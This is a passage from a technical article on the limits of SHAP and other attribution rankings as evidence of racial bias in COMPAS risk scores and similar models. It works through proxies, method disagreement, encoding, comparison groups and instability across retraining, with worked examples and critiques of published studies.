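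| Criterion | Usual meaning | SHAP version | Race | Shuffled race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Scores are independent of race | The mean absolute SHAP value of race is near zero | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Equality of opportunity | Scores are independent of race among people with no new arrest | Among these people, race's SHAP values have the same distribution in both groups | 0.100 | 0.012 |
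| Equalized odds | The same also holds among people with a new arrest | The distributions also match among people with a new arrest | 0.110 | 0.010 |

The SHAP versions measure different things from the original criteria. The classifier that flags young white and older Black defendants satisfies demographic parity, because it flags half of each racial group, but it fails the SHAP version, because race ties with age for first place. The priors-only model passes the SHAP version, because race has a marginal SHAP value of zero, but it fails demographic parity, because it flags 50% of Black defendants and 30% of white ones.

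The three SHAP versions can also measure the same thing. Suppose a score adds a fixed amount b for being Black. Race's SHAP value is then b higher for every Black defendant than for every white defendant, whether or not they are rearrested, so the Wasserstein distance is b for both outcomes. If the groups are the same size, the values are b/2 and −b/2, and the mean absolute value is b/2. The COMPAS figures of 0.05, 0.100 and 0.110 fit this pattern closely. All three probably reflect how much the surrogate relies directly on race, whereas the original criteria can conflict on the same model.

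The paper then uses race's SHAP values to correct predictions. An existing method evens out error costs between groups by choosing people at random from one group and replacing their predictions with the group's base rate. The new version first chooses people whose race pushed their prediction further from the base rate. In a test on COMPAS data, it selected 224 people.

| Average of the two error costs | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap |
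|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.425 | 0.410 | 0.016 |
| Random selection | 0.425 | 0.420 | 0.005 |
| Selection by SHAP value | 0.425 | 0.445 | 0.020 |

Random selection closed most of the gap, while selection by SHAP value overshot and left a slightly larger gap in the other direction, although the paper describes the two corrections as quite similar. Selection by SHAP value also reduced accuracy for Black defendants from 68.0% to 64.3%, while random selection reduced it to 66.5%. In this test, a large attribution for race was a poor guide to whose prediction to change, at least for equalising errors.

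### Cohort Shapley values for the tool's errors

Cohort Shapley needs no surrogate, so it can be applied to the tool's own decisions. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021) applied it to several outcomes for the same 5,278 defendants in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the expected value of each outcome once a defendant's race is known. A flag means a COMPAS score of 5 or more.

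| Outcome | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| The tool flags the person | −10.1 | +6.7 |
| Police arrest the person again | −4.8 | +3.2 |
| The flag is a false positive | −3.3 | +2.2 |
| The lack of a flag is a false negative | +2.1 | −1.4 |

Black defendants are therefore more exposed to false positives and white defendants to false negatives, as ProPublica found. The figures look smaller than ProPublica's because they are shares of all defendants, including those for whom that kind of error is impossible. When Mase and colleagues looked only at people with no new arrest, the disadvantage for Black defendants was larger, and the values for the two groups no longer overlapped.

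Race changes the expected flag about twice as much as it changes the expected rearrest. The tool may exaggerate the difference between the groups, but a cut-off can have the same effect even when every probability is accurate. Suppose a score correctly gives each defendant either a 30% or a 60% chance of rearrest, and the court flags everyone in the 60% category. If that category contains 60% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants, the flag rates differ by 20 points, while the rearrest rates, 48% and 42%, differ by only 6.

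The published averages also don't rank the inputs by importance, because they average signed values. Among Black defendants, race raises the expected flag by 6.7 points on average, the number of priors by 1.6 and age by 1.2. Being Black raises every Black defendant's value, but priors raise some people's values and lower others', so their effects largely cancel out. In the three-input risk score from earlier, the average signed SHAP value among Black defendants is 0.05 for race and zero for both priors and age, although race ranks last by mean absolute value.

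Mase and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair. They warn that a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of the effects. They also point out that cohort Shapley does not address whether a particular defendant would have received a different prediction if only their race had been different. Race can therefore have a high value even when the classifier does not rely on it directly.

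### From "ranks high" to "unfair"

Marginal SHAP avoids that ambiguity because it assigns race a nonzero value only if the model uses race. A high rank still does not show that the model is unfair, or even that it relies heavily on race.

The rank of race depends on the other inputs as well as on race. Suppose the developers of the three-input risk score cut the points for priors and for being under 25 to 0.08 each and leave the points for being Black at 0.1. The mean absolute SHAP values for priors and age fall to 0.038 and 0.026, while race stays at 0.050 and moves from last place to first. For the same reason, it is hard to compare fifth place among nine inputs with fifth place among 210. An auditor should report the size of the attribution, in the units of the score, next to the rank.

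Ranking by absolute value also discards the direction of the effect. If the risk score subtracted 0.1 for being Black instead of adding it, every mean absolute SHAP value would stay the same, and so would the ranking. But when priors and age are unrelated to race, this change would move Black defendants' average score from 0.1 above white defendants' to 0.1 below it. An auditor needs the signed values for each group to tell which group the model favours.

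A model may even use race in a way that narrows a gap in average scores. The priors-only model gives Black defendants an average score of 0.5 and white defendants 0.3. Subtracting 0.2 from each Black defendant's score closes this gap but raises race's mean absolute SHAP value from zero to 0.1. The model now relies directly on race, because a Black and a white defendant with the same record get different scores. Whether that is acceptable is an ethical and legal question that cannot be settled by the size of the attribution.

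Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, found this kind of increase on COMPAS data. Their models link people in a network and smooth their data, for example towards that of their nearest neighbours, then make predictions with a linear formula. Race accounted for a larger share of total SHAP importance in these models than in ordinary logistic regression. The researchers interpret the increase as "fairness through awareness", in which a model uses a protected attribute to counteract bias, and note that an earlier method for reducing bias had the same effect.

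The evidence is mixed on whether the higher attribution helped. Averaged over COMPAS, Adult and German Credit, the nearest-neighbour version reduced the gap in positive prediction rates by about 13 percentage points compared with logistic regression. Two versions that combined different networks increased the gap by about 1 and 6 points. In simulated data, the models also gave the protected attribute more weight than logistic regression did, but Pérez-Peralta and colleagues found that this was not enough to remove the group bias. A higher attribution for race can therefore occur with either a smaller or a larger gap.

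In the COMPAS data, using sex, a protected attribute, might correct an error. According to Mase and colleagues, learning that a defendant is a woman lowers the expected chance of rearrest by 8.5 points but that of a flag by only 0.2. The 0.2 is an average of a 2.5-point increase for white women and a 2.5-point decrease for Black women. Women are therefore rearrested less often than the flags imply, by a wider margin than Black defendants are. A tool that gave more weight to sex could reduce this error, and sex would then rank higher.

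### What a low rank leaves open

A low marginal SHAP value for race is evidence about direct reliance only. In the priors-only model, race has a value of zero for every defendant despite the gap of 0.2 in average scores. Because the SHAP values for each person add up to the difference between their prediction and the overall average, an auditor can trace the gap to individual inputs:

average score of Black defendants − average score of white defendants = Σ [ average φᵢ among Black defendants − average φᵢ among white defendants ],

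where the sum covers every input i. In the priors-only model, a defendant with many priors has a SHAP value of +0.6 for priors, and anyone else has −0.4. The average is +0.1 among the Black defendants and −0.1 among the white ones, so priors account for the whole gap of 0.2. The race row contributes nothing. In the adjusted model that subtracts 0.2 for being Black, priors still contribute 0.2, but race contributes −0.2, and the total is zero.

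An auditor can therefore learn little about the size of the gap from the size of the race row. An auditor who looked only at that row would clear the model with the 20-point gap and question the model that has no gap.

A low value can also understate direct reliance if race shares its effect with another input. *Variable importance without impossible data* notes that including both a protected variable and a strongly related unprotected one can make the protected one look less important than it is. Suppose nearly all Black defendants in a county, and almost no white ones, live in one neighbourhood. A score that adds 0.1 for being Black would make almost the same predictions as one that adds 0.05 for being Black and 0.05 for living there. The mean absolute SHAP value for race would be half as large in the second score, but the gap between the groups would hardly change.

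### Deleting the race column

Developers sometimes respond to a high attribution by removing race from the inputs. Race then has no attribution to rank, but the model can still learn the same pattern from other columns.

For example, suppose a score adds 0.1 for being Black and nothing for where people live. Half the defendants are Black and half are white. In this city, 90% of the Black defendants and 10% of the white ones live in the north, and the rest live in the south. The developers delete the race column and fit a new score that comes as close as possible to the old one. In the north, 90% of defendants are Black, so the old score added 0.09 on average. In the south it added 0.01. The new score therefore adds 0.08 for living in the north.

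| | With the race column | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Points for being Black | 0.10 | Not an input |
| Points for living in the north | 0 | 0.08 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value of race | 0.05 | No row |
| Mean absolute SHAP value of neighbourhood | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gap in average scores | 0.10 | 0.064 |

After the race column is deleted, almost two thirds of the gap remains, and the model relies on a proxy that it previously ignored. White defendants who live in the north also get higher scores than before. Race no longer appears in the ranking, but the remaining disparity is harder to trace.

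An auditor could add race to the analysis afterward and use conditional SHAP or cohort Shapley, but a nonzero value would be ambiguous in the way described above. Looking for proxies among the remaining inputs is also difficult. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), which deals with lending, notes that practitioners often sort possible proxies into low, medium and high categories without thresholds that work across demographic groups. Some measures also miss associations that hold for only part of a group.

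### Low attributions and large gaps in the Adult data

A recent example uses the Adult census data and keeps race among the inputs. *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) presents a code editor extension that checks a dataset for bias before developers build their own model. The extension trains a small neural network on the data and computes SHAP values and group fairness measures for that network. On Adult, the network's income predictions were 84% accurate.

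| Input | Global SHAP importance, in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Years of education | 0.891 |
| Age | 0.690 |
| Marital status | 0.688 |
| Race | 0.010 |

The demographic parity ratio for race was 0.564, well below the four-fifths benchmark. One racial group received the favourable prediction just over half as often as the other.

A direct effect of race can explain very little of that gap. If a fixed race effect had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.010 and the smaller group made up 10% of the sample, group membership would change the log-odds by about 0.056, and so the odds by less than 6%. Most of the gap must therefore come from other inputs whose values differ between the groups. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari reach the same conclusion and call it a form of proxy discrimination. The figures are evidence of proxy reliance in the broad sense, but they do not identify the proxy or show whether using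 it is justified.

The ratio is rough. The tool splits each protected attribute into two groups at zero, which suits a two-valued attribute but not the five race categories in Adult, as the developers acknowledge. They also computed the fairness results from only 500 people, and Zaccour and colleagues' simulations showed that a sample of that size can be unreliable. The network is a stand-in, and another model trained on the same data could have a different gap.

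The same tool classed 96% of the 500 people as cases of individual discrimination, which is not good evidence of direct reliance on race, though it seems to contradict the low attribution for race. The tool varied each person's protected attributes, averaged the predicted probabilities, and computed the entropy of the average, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50%. A network that predicted 50% for someone whatever their race, sex, age or native country would therefore get the maximum score for discrimination, although changing those attributes had no effect. The measure also varies all four attributes together, so a high score could reflect age, which alone ranks second in the SHAP results.

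### Tracing associations with a fuzzy cognitive map

In *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, Grau, Nápoles and colleagues (2023) set out to show that a low SHAP value for a protected attribute does not rule out bias through other inputs. They trained random forests on Adult and German Credit, computed SHAP values, and measured how strongly each input was associated with the protected attributes, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The table shows some of their results for Adult, which has 14 inputs.

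| Input | SHAP rank | Global SHAP value | Association with sex | Association with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 1 | 0.066 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Relationship | 2 | 0.055 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Occupation | 4 | 0.040 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Sex | 9 | 0.014 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Race | 13 | 0.004 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Native country | 14 | 0.003 | 0.07 | 0.41 |

Sex ranks ninth, but the two highest-ranked inputs both carry a good deal of information about it. The relationship column, for instance, includes the categories "husband" and "wife". Native country, the input most closely associated with race, ranks last, so this table contains no comparable sign of an important proxy for race. Associations between pairs of columns can still miss a proxy that combines several inputs.

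Grau and colleagues then tried to combine the two kinds of evidence in a fuzzy cognitive map, a network with one node for each input. The association between two inputs determines the strength of the link between their nodes. Each node starts at the input's SHAP value for one person and passes some of its value to its neighbours, over and over. In symbols,

new values = φ × (current values × W, rescaled to length 1) + (1 − φ) × starting values,

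where W is the table of associations and φ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the links have. The researchers interpret an increase at a protected attribute's node as implicit bias. For one person in the Adult data, the value for sex rose from almost zero to 0.3 when φ was 0.8, and race rose from 0.05 to 0.14.

The links, however, come from the dataset, not the model. In the priors-only model, a Black defendant with many priors has starting values of 0.6 for priors and zero for race, and the association between the two is about 0.2. If φ is 0.8 and each input has an association of 1 with itself, the values settle at about 0.77 for priors and 0.47 for race. A model that used only race, also starting at 0.6, would end with the same two numbers reversed. The map therefore gives race a large value in both cases, even though the first model does not use race directly and its only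 proxy for race, priors, is weak.

The rescaling also makes increases hard to interpret. SHAP values are usually small, and the formula stretches the whole set to length 1 at each step, so a node's value can rise even if its importance relative to the others stays the same. Grau and colleagues partly address this by comparing the final order of the inputs with the SHAP order. For one person in the Adult data, sex moved from near the bottom to second place. Their evidence covers only two people from each dataset, and the "gender" column in German Credit mixes sex with marital status. The table of associations is a clearer argument against relying on a low rank than the map is.

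In the same study, race's global SHAP value on Adult is 0.004, but race lowered one randomly selected person's chance of a favourable prediction by 0.06. For another person, race lowered it by 0.09, more than any other input did. If 0.004 is a mean absolute value, at most one person in 15 can have a value of 0.06 or more. So either these two people were unusual, or 0.004 is an average in which positive and negative values cancelled out. Either way, race ranked near the bottom globally but had a large effect on some people's predictions.

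### Rankings before and after a fairness constraint

If a ranking were a good guide to fairness, making a model fairer should noticeably change the ranking. Anderson and Visweswaran tested this by training each of four kinds of model twice on the COMPAS data, once normally and once under a constraint that limited differences in error rates between Black and non-Black defendants. They measured unfairness as the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in false positive rates and the other in the share of rearrested people whom the model flags. The constraint reduced this measure from 31–40 percentage points to 3–6.5.

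They compared the SHAP rankings before and after using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. If d is the number of places each input moved and n is the number of inputs, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

| Model | Correlation, everyone | Correlation, Black defendants | Correlation, non-Black defendants | Accuracy before and after |
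|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 75%, 74% |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 74%, 72% |
| Boosted trees | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 74%, 73% |
| Neural network | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 74%, 65% |

The models have nine inputs, so a correlation of 0.95 between two rankings means the squared changes in rank add up to only 6. This happens if one input moves two places and the two inputs it passes each shift by one. So the logistic regression's ranking hardly changed, even though the model lost most of its gap in error rates. An auditor who saw the two rankings without the error rates would have had little reason to prefer either model.

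This can happen because a constraint may change the direction or size of an input's effect without changing the input's rank. The risk score that subtracts 0.1 for being Black instead of adding it is an extreme example, with a correlation of exactly 1. Spearman's correlation also covers all the inputs together, so it does not show how far race moved in the ranking.

The neural network's ranking changed most, but its accuracy also fell by nine percentage points, so some of the reordering may reflect a worse model rather than a fairer one. In the random forest, the ranking changed more for Black defendants than for everyone else, a difference the overall figure does not show.

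Anderson and Visweswaran describe several of the changes as statistically significant, but their test does not support this. It checks whether the data can rule out the possibility that two rankings are unrelated. With only nine inputs, even a correlation of 0.72 is too weak to rule this out at their 1% level, and they treat that result as evidence that the rankings differ. The correlations are more informative than the significance marks.

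Popoola and Sheppard argue more generally that fair outcomes and fair explanations are separate properties, and that explanations computed after training cannot prove that either the model or its reasoning is fair. This applies even when everyone involved is honest. A developer who wants to hide a model's reliance on race can make race rank low, so a low ranking reported by an interested party is weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on race.

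The table shows what an auditor can infer about the model that the attributions explain. If that model is a surrogate, the conclusions about direct reliance do not apply to the original model.

| Result for race | Direct reliance | Proxy reliance | Group disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rank by marginal SHAP | Present, though its size depends on the attribution and not the rank | Unknown | Unknown, since using race may widen or narrow a gap |
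| Low rank by marginal SHAP, with values above zero | Present, perhaps small on average, but possibly decisive for some people | Unknown | Unknown |
| Marginal SHAP value of zero for everyone | None found | Unknown | Unknown |
| No row, because race is not an input | Impossible | Unknown | Unknown |
| High rank by conditional SHAP or cohort Shapley | Unknown | Possible | Likely, but not certain |

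## Would another auditor get the same ranking?

Two auditors can examine the same classifier in good faith and still rank race differently. They might choose different attribution methods, encode the inputs differently or compare defendants with different reference groups. If they train their own models, chance differences in training can also change the ranking.

### LIME, SHAP and gradient methods

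Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always apply more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, by which they meant different top features, a different order or different signs. All but one thought the values could not be compared directly, because a LIME coefficient and a SHAP value are different kinds of number.

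The researchers then compared LIME and Kernel SHAP with four gradient-based methods. A gradient measures how fast the model's output changes when an input changes slightly. The plain gradient method reports the gradient itself, and SmoothGrad averages it over slightly altered copies of the case. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the input's value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline case to the actual case, then multiplies that average by how much the input differs between the two.

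The three-input risk score from earlier shows how such methods can disagree. For the young Black defendant with fewer than three priors, LIME puts priors ahead of age, SHAP puts age ahead of priors, and both put race last. Gradient × input gives priors 0 because the defendant's value for "three or more priors" is zero, so race, at 0.1, moves up to second place behind age, at 0.2. The table applies Krishna and colleagues' six measures of agreement, with the first four measures calculated on the top two features.

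| Measure | Definition | LIME and SHAP | SHAP and gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that both lists contain | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both lists contain in the same position | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 1 | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 | 0.5 |
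| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over all three inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs that both lists put in the same order | 0.67 | 0.67 |

LIME and SHAP give race the same rank but order the other features differently. Their rank correlation is the same as that between SHAP and gradient × input, which give race different ranks. An auditor who wants to know whether the result for race depends on the method should compare race's rank under each method directly.

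For the COMPAS experiment, Krishna and colleagues used 4,937 defendants and seven features: age, race, sex, priors, the degree of the charge, length of stay in jail, and rearrest within two years. Their models predict whether the COMPAS tool rated a defendant as high or low risk, so they are surrogates for the tool. With a neural network, the attribution methods agreed somewhat more on which features belonged in the top five than on their order or signs. Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because any two top-five lists drawn from seven features share at least three. Two random lists share 71% of their entries on average, but have the same feature in a given position only 14% of the time.

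For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both compute slopes, consistently agreed, as did gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, which both multiply slopes by values. The methods in the first group strongly disagreed with those in the second.

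Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, perhaps because its 20 features allow many more possible rankings. It was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

Krishna and colleagues then asked 25 researchers and practitioners to compare pairs of explanations from the COMPAS network and say which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

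*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much attribution methods disagree when they train a model. This would make audits easier to reproduce, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Training this way also changes the model, so it can't settle a dispute about one already in use. An auditor of an existing model can instead choose the method that matches the question and name it before seeing any results. For direct reliance, that method is marginal SHAP.

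### How the inputs are encoded

Hwang and colleagues tested how much ordinary choices about data preparation affect SHAP rankings. They used census survey records of 46,144 people in Virginia to predict who earned more than $50,000. They trained one model on exact ages and others on ages grouped into ranges that had either equal widths or equal numbers of people.

For some people, grouping ages into ranges moved age by as many as 20 places in the ranking. Where age had ranked first, it often dropped by three to five places. Age became more important again as the number of ranges increased, since the model then had more detail to use. The effect varied between age ranges, and between people the model classified correctly and those it classified incorrectly. The data have only eight inputs, so a move of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts the one-hot columns of other inputs separately.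 An auditor who added together the attributions for each input's columns would see smaller moves.

The results also depended on how race was encoded. Separating white people from everyone else barely changed the average SHAP value of race but greatly reduced the share of people for whom race ranked first. Separating Asian people from everyone else reduced both. Merging white people with Asian people, or with Black people, could reduce the importance of race to almost zero.

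Merging racial categories can lower the SHAP value for race. Suppose 40% of a court's defendants are white, 40% are Black and 20% are Asian, and a score adds 0.1 for being Black. Race then has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.048. If the developers merge Black and white defendants into one category and refit the score with no proxies available, the best fit adds 0.05 for everyone in the merged category, and the value for race falls to 0.016.

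The fall is real in one sense, because the new score treats Black and white defendants alike. But if proxies for race had been available, the new score could have used them instead, as in the earlier example of deleting the race column. Hwang and colleagues likewise trained a new model for each encoding when they tested sensitivity to encoding, so their rankings describe different models.

COMPAS studies differ in these ways, merging or dropping different racial groups and recording age in more or less detail. Recording age coarsely can also raise the importance of race, and may have done so in ProPublica's regression. An auditor of a deployed model can avoid most of these problems by keeping the model's own encoding, but one who trains a surrogate has to choose an encoding and should check whether race's rank changes under other reasonable choices.

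### The comparison group

Auditors usually compute SHAP values against the whole dataset, but a defendant might want a comparison with people the court did not flag, or with white defendants of the same age and record. The table gives marginal SHAP values for the same defendant as before, whose score is 0.50, against four comparison groups.

| Comparison group | Three or more priors | Under 25 | Black | Place of race |
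|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | −0.12 | +0.16 | +0.05 | Third |
| Defendants who are not flagged | 0 | +0.18 | +0.06 | Second |
| White defendants under 25 with fewer than three priors | 0 | 0 | +0.10 | First |
| Black defendants | −0.12 | +0.16 | 0 | Third |

All four rows are correct. The last comparison cannot reveal direct reliance on race, because everyone in it is Black.

*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) applied the same idea to COMPAS scores for violent reoffending. Watson fitted a random forest to the scores, using age, priors, race, sex and whether the charge was a felony, and then treated the forest as the model to audit. Watson focused on the 264 defendants with the highest predicted risk, 94% of whom were Black, compared with 60% of the whole dataset.

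Watson computed marginal, conditional and causal SHAP values. The causal version requires the auditor to assume which inputs affect which others. Watson assumed that age, sex and race affect priors and the charge, but not the reverse. Watson calls this version "interventional", a name that other researchers use for marginal SHAP. The causal version gave race a higher attribution than the marginal version did, because it also counts race's effects through the criminal record.

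In the earlier priors-only model, the causal version gives race 0.05, as conditional SHAP does. In the model that uses only race, it gives race the full 0.5, as marginal SHAP does, because changing someone's record would not change their race. The causal version is better than conditional SHAP at not crediting an unused input that merely correlates with race, but its results depend on which causes the auditor assumes.

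Watson then narrowed the comparison group from the whole dataset to 356 people aged 33 or younger who had at least one prior but were in the lower half of predicted risk. This significantly widened the gap between Black and white defendants' attributions for race under marginal SHAP.

The gap could not widen this way if the score simply added points for each input. Changing the comparison group would then shift Black and white defendants' values by the same amount, and the gap would still equal the points for being Black. The wider gap therefore suggests that the effect of race in the forest depends on other inputs, such as age or priors. But only about 16 of the 264 high-risk defendants were not Black, so if Watson measured the gap within this group, the comparison includes very few white defendants.

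Watson thinks the best reference distribution depends on the question. The marginal version suits an audit of what a model has learned, while the other two suit questions about the wider system in which the inputs affect one another. Watson also suggests choosing the comparison group that leads to the best decision for the person asking, who in the COMPAS example is a 21-year-old Black defendant deciding whether to sue. Winning has a reward of 5 and losing a reward of −1, so the expected reward rises with any evidence of bias, and Watson prefers the narrower group partly for that reason. This is a poor rule for an audit because it favours whichever comparison makes bias look more likely. An auditor should choose the comparison group before seeing the values.

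### Training the model again

Even with the method, encoding and comparison group fixed, a retrained model can give a different ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are collinear, or strongly correlated with one another, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives one input a larger attribution than another, the ranking puts it higher.
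- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: for every pair of inputs, the ranking puts one above the other.

In the earlier example, nearly all of a county's Black defendants, and almost none of its white ones, live in one neighbourhood. If half the defendants are Black, two training runs might produce these scores, which give almost identical predictions.

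| | Points for being Black | Points for the neighbourhood | SHAP importance of race | SHAP importance of neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Second run | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.015 | 0.035 |

The proof needs only two such models, f and f′, where input j has a larger attribution than input k in f but a smaller one in f′. A complete ranking must put one of the two inputs higher. Suppose it puts j higher. A stable ranking must then keep j higher for f′, but a ranking faithful to f′ must put k higher, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking puts k higher. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

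If two inputs play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, then for any model that ranks one input higher, there is an equally accurate model that ranks the other higher. Conditional SHAP does not avoid the problem in this situation.

Correlation between two features is not enough to make their ranking unstable. In a set of 32,581 LendingClub loans, borrowers' ages and the lengths of their credit histories had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions. Retraining did not destabilise the order of this pair or of the other two correlated pairs.

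What matters is how large the average difference between two attributions is compared with its variation across training runs. If the average difference is Δ and the standard deviation is σ, the share of runs that reverse the usual order is approximately

p = Φ(−|Δ| / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two auditors who each train one model will disagree about the order with probability 2p(1 − p).

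| Average difference | Runs that reverse the usual order | Chance that two auditors disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| σ | 16% | 27% |
| 2σ | 2% | 4% |

Caraker and colleagues found that the stability of feature rankings differed widely between models and attribution methods on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. They called a pair of features unstable if its order reversed in more than 10% of runs. For boosted trees, 37% of pairs were unstable, and for neural networks, 87%. In a separate comparison, the figure was 41% with SHAP and 91% with permutation importance. Some of this instability came from changing the test data along with the model. With a fixed test set, 23% of pairs were unstable for boosted trees.

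### The fairness-audit theorem

Caraker and colleagues apply their result to an audit in which the auditor trains one model and checks whether a proxy for a protected attribute ranks above an unprotected input. In their example, the proxy is zip code, which stands in for race, and the unprotected input is income bracket. Zip code might rank third after one training run and eighth after another.

The theorem has two conditions. The proxy and the other input must be strongly correlated, and their average importance must be similar, with

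|Δ| < zσ / √M,

where M is the number of models, here 1, and z is the cut-off of a significance test. Caraker and colleagues conclude that the audit flags the proxy with a probability of one half, apart from a small error in the normal approximation. Two independent audits would then reach opposite conclusions half the time.

That conclusion is too strong for the second condition. With one model and the usual cut-off of 1.96, a difference of σ satisfies the condition, but under the paper's formula the more important input then ranks first in 84% of runs. The two orders are equally likely only if the inputs have equal average importance, although the ranking can also be unreliable when their average importance is close.

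The theorem also covers only the order of two inputs. In the county example, race outranks neighbourhood in just one of the two runs, but both scores add points for being Black. An auditor who asks whether the model relies directly on race at all would therefore get the same answer from both.

### How common the problem is

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10% of the models reversed the usual order of at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5.

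| Datasets | Number | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 features | 34 | 35% |
| 20 or more features | 43 | 93% |
| All | 77 | 68% |

They describe the survey's 68% as a conservative estimate, because 20 models often fail to reveal instability. A pair whose true reversal rate is 10% would cross the survey's threshold only 32% of the time. But a pair with a true rate of 5% would still cross it 7.5% of the time, and one crossing is enough for a dataset to count as unstable. With 20 independent pairs of this kind, the chance of at least one crossing is 79%. The 68% is therefore not a strict lower limit, and part of the increase with the number of features comes from having more pairs to test.

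The survey also does not record how often race, sex or age belongs to an unstable pair. In separate tests of all pairs of features, 10 of 91 pairs were unstable on Adult and 47 of 190 on German Credit. Most pairs kept their order, so a dataset can count as unstable even if race's rank hardly changes.

Boosted trees that use every row and column give the same ranking whatever the seed, because their training involves no randomness. But when Caraker and colleagues trained such models on different random samples of 80% of the rows, the order of some pairs of features changed. Two auditors with slightly different versions of the COMPAS data could therefore also get different rankings.

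### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. The auditor trains about 25 models with different seeds, computes each input's mean absolute SHAP value in every model, and averages the results. The auditor then tests each pair of inputs with

Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M),

and reports a tie if Z is below 1.96. In the county example, race and neighbourhood would both average 0.025, and the report would list them as tied.

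On German Credit, rankings from five models differed on whether the borrower's job or having a telephone mattered more, with a reversal rate of 40%. Averaging over 25 models reduced the rate to zero on German Credit and to below 1% in simulated data.

Some pairs need far more. To keep reversals to 5%, the formula is

M ≥ 2.71 × σ² / Δ²,

so 11 models are enough if the difference is half the standard deviation, but about 120 are needed if it is 15% of it. Two measurements of tumour size in the breast cancer data had a difference of about that size, and averages of 25 models still reversed their order 30% of the time. The rate fell to zero with 50 models, but Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50, so this may simply mean that every average used the same models.

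A tie may mean that the inputs are equally important on average, or that the auditor trained too few models to detect a difference. Reporting the estimated difference and its uncertainty next to the tie would let readers tell which is the case.

### One deployed model or a training procedure

The impossibility result undermines claims about what a training procedure produces more than claims about one fixed model. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed pipeline with a fixed seed gives a reproducible ranking. If a court uses the model from the first run, auditors do not need a ranking that holds for the second run's model. They can run the deployed model. If they agree on the method, encoding and comparison group, their results should differ only by sampling error.

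The average over many models could even mislead that court. The average importance of race is 0.025, but its importance in the model that scored the defendants is 0.035. A developer can't defend a model's reliance on race by showing that a retrained version would rely on it less, because the deployed model scored the defendants.

Averages over training runs are better suited to questions about more than one trained model. A researcher who writes that race is the third most important predictor of rearrest is making a claim about the data, and another training run could overturn it. If a developer retrains a model every month and publishes one ranking for all the versions, that ranking could be wrong for some of them. Retraining could also change the main reason a lender gives to refused borrowers.

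Audits of the COMPAS tool are especially likely to produce different rankings because each outside auditor trains a new surrogate model. The ranking can change between audits even if Northpointe doesn't change the tool.

### Orderings that all good models share

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, also allow the ranking to leave some pairs undecided, but they don't average. They report that one input is more important than another only if every model in the Rashomon set agrees. For a case x, the rule is

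input i ranks at or below input j if |φᵢ(f, x)| ≤ |φⱼ(f, x)| for every model f in the Rashomon set.

The rule applies only to inputs whose attributions have the same sign in every good model. It produces a partial order, which leaves some inputs unranked relative to each other. This order compares inputs for one prediction, while model class reliance gives a range for each group of inputs across the whole dataset.

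Laberge and colleagues compare the partial order with averaging on simulated data in which two inputs play identical roles. They trained five neural networks, and for one case four of them ranked the second input above the first. Averaging the attributions or the ranks therefore put the second input on top, even though neither input matters more in the simulated data. The network that disagreed was the second most accurate of the five. The partial order does not rank either of the two inputs above the other, but it puts both above a third, as all five networks did.

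If all the averaged models are in the Rashomon set, any input that ranks above another in the partial order also ranks above it in these averages. The averages also rank pairs of inputs that the partial order leaves unranked.

For some kinds of model, an auditor can use a formula to check whether good models agree, instead of training thousands of versions. Laberge and colleagues used kernel ridge regression, which predicts by comparing a case with stored examples. The good models of this kind form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, in the space of the model's coefficients. The formula gives the lowest and highest values of each attribution within that ellipsoid.

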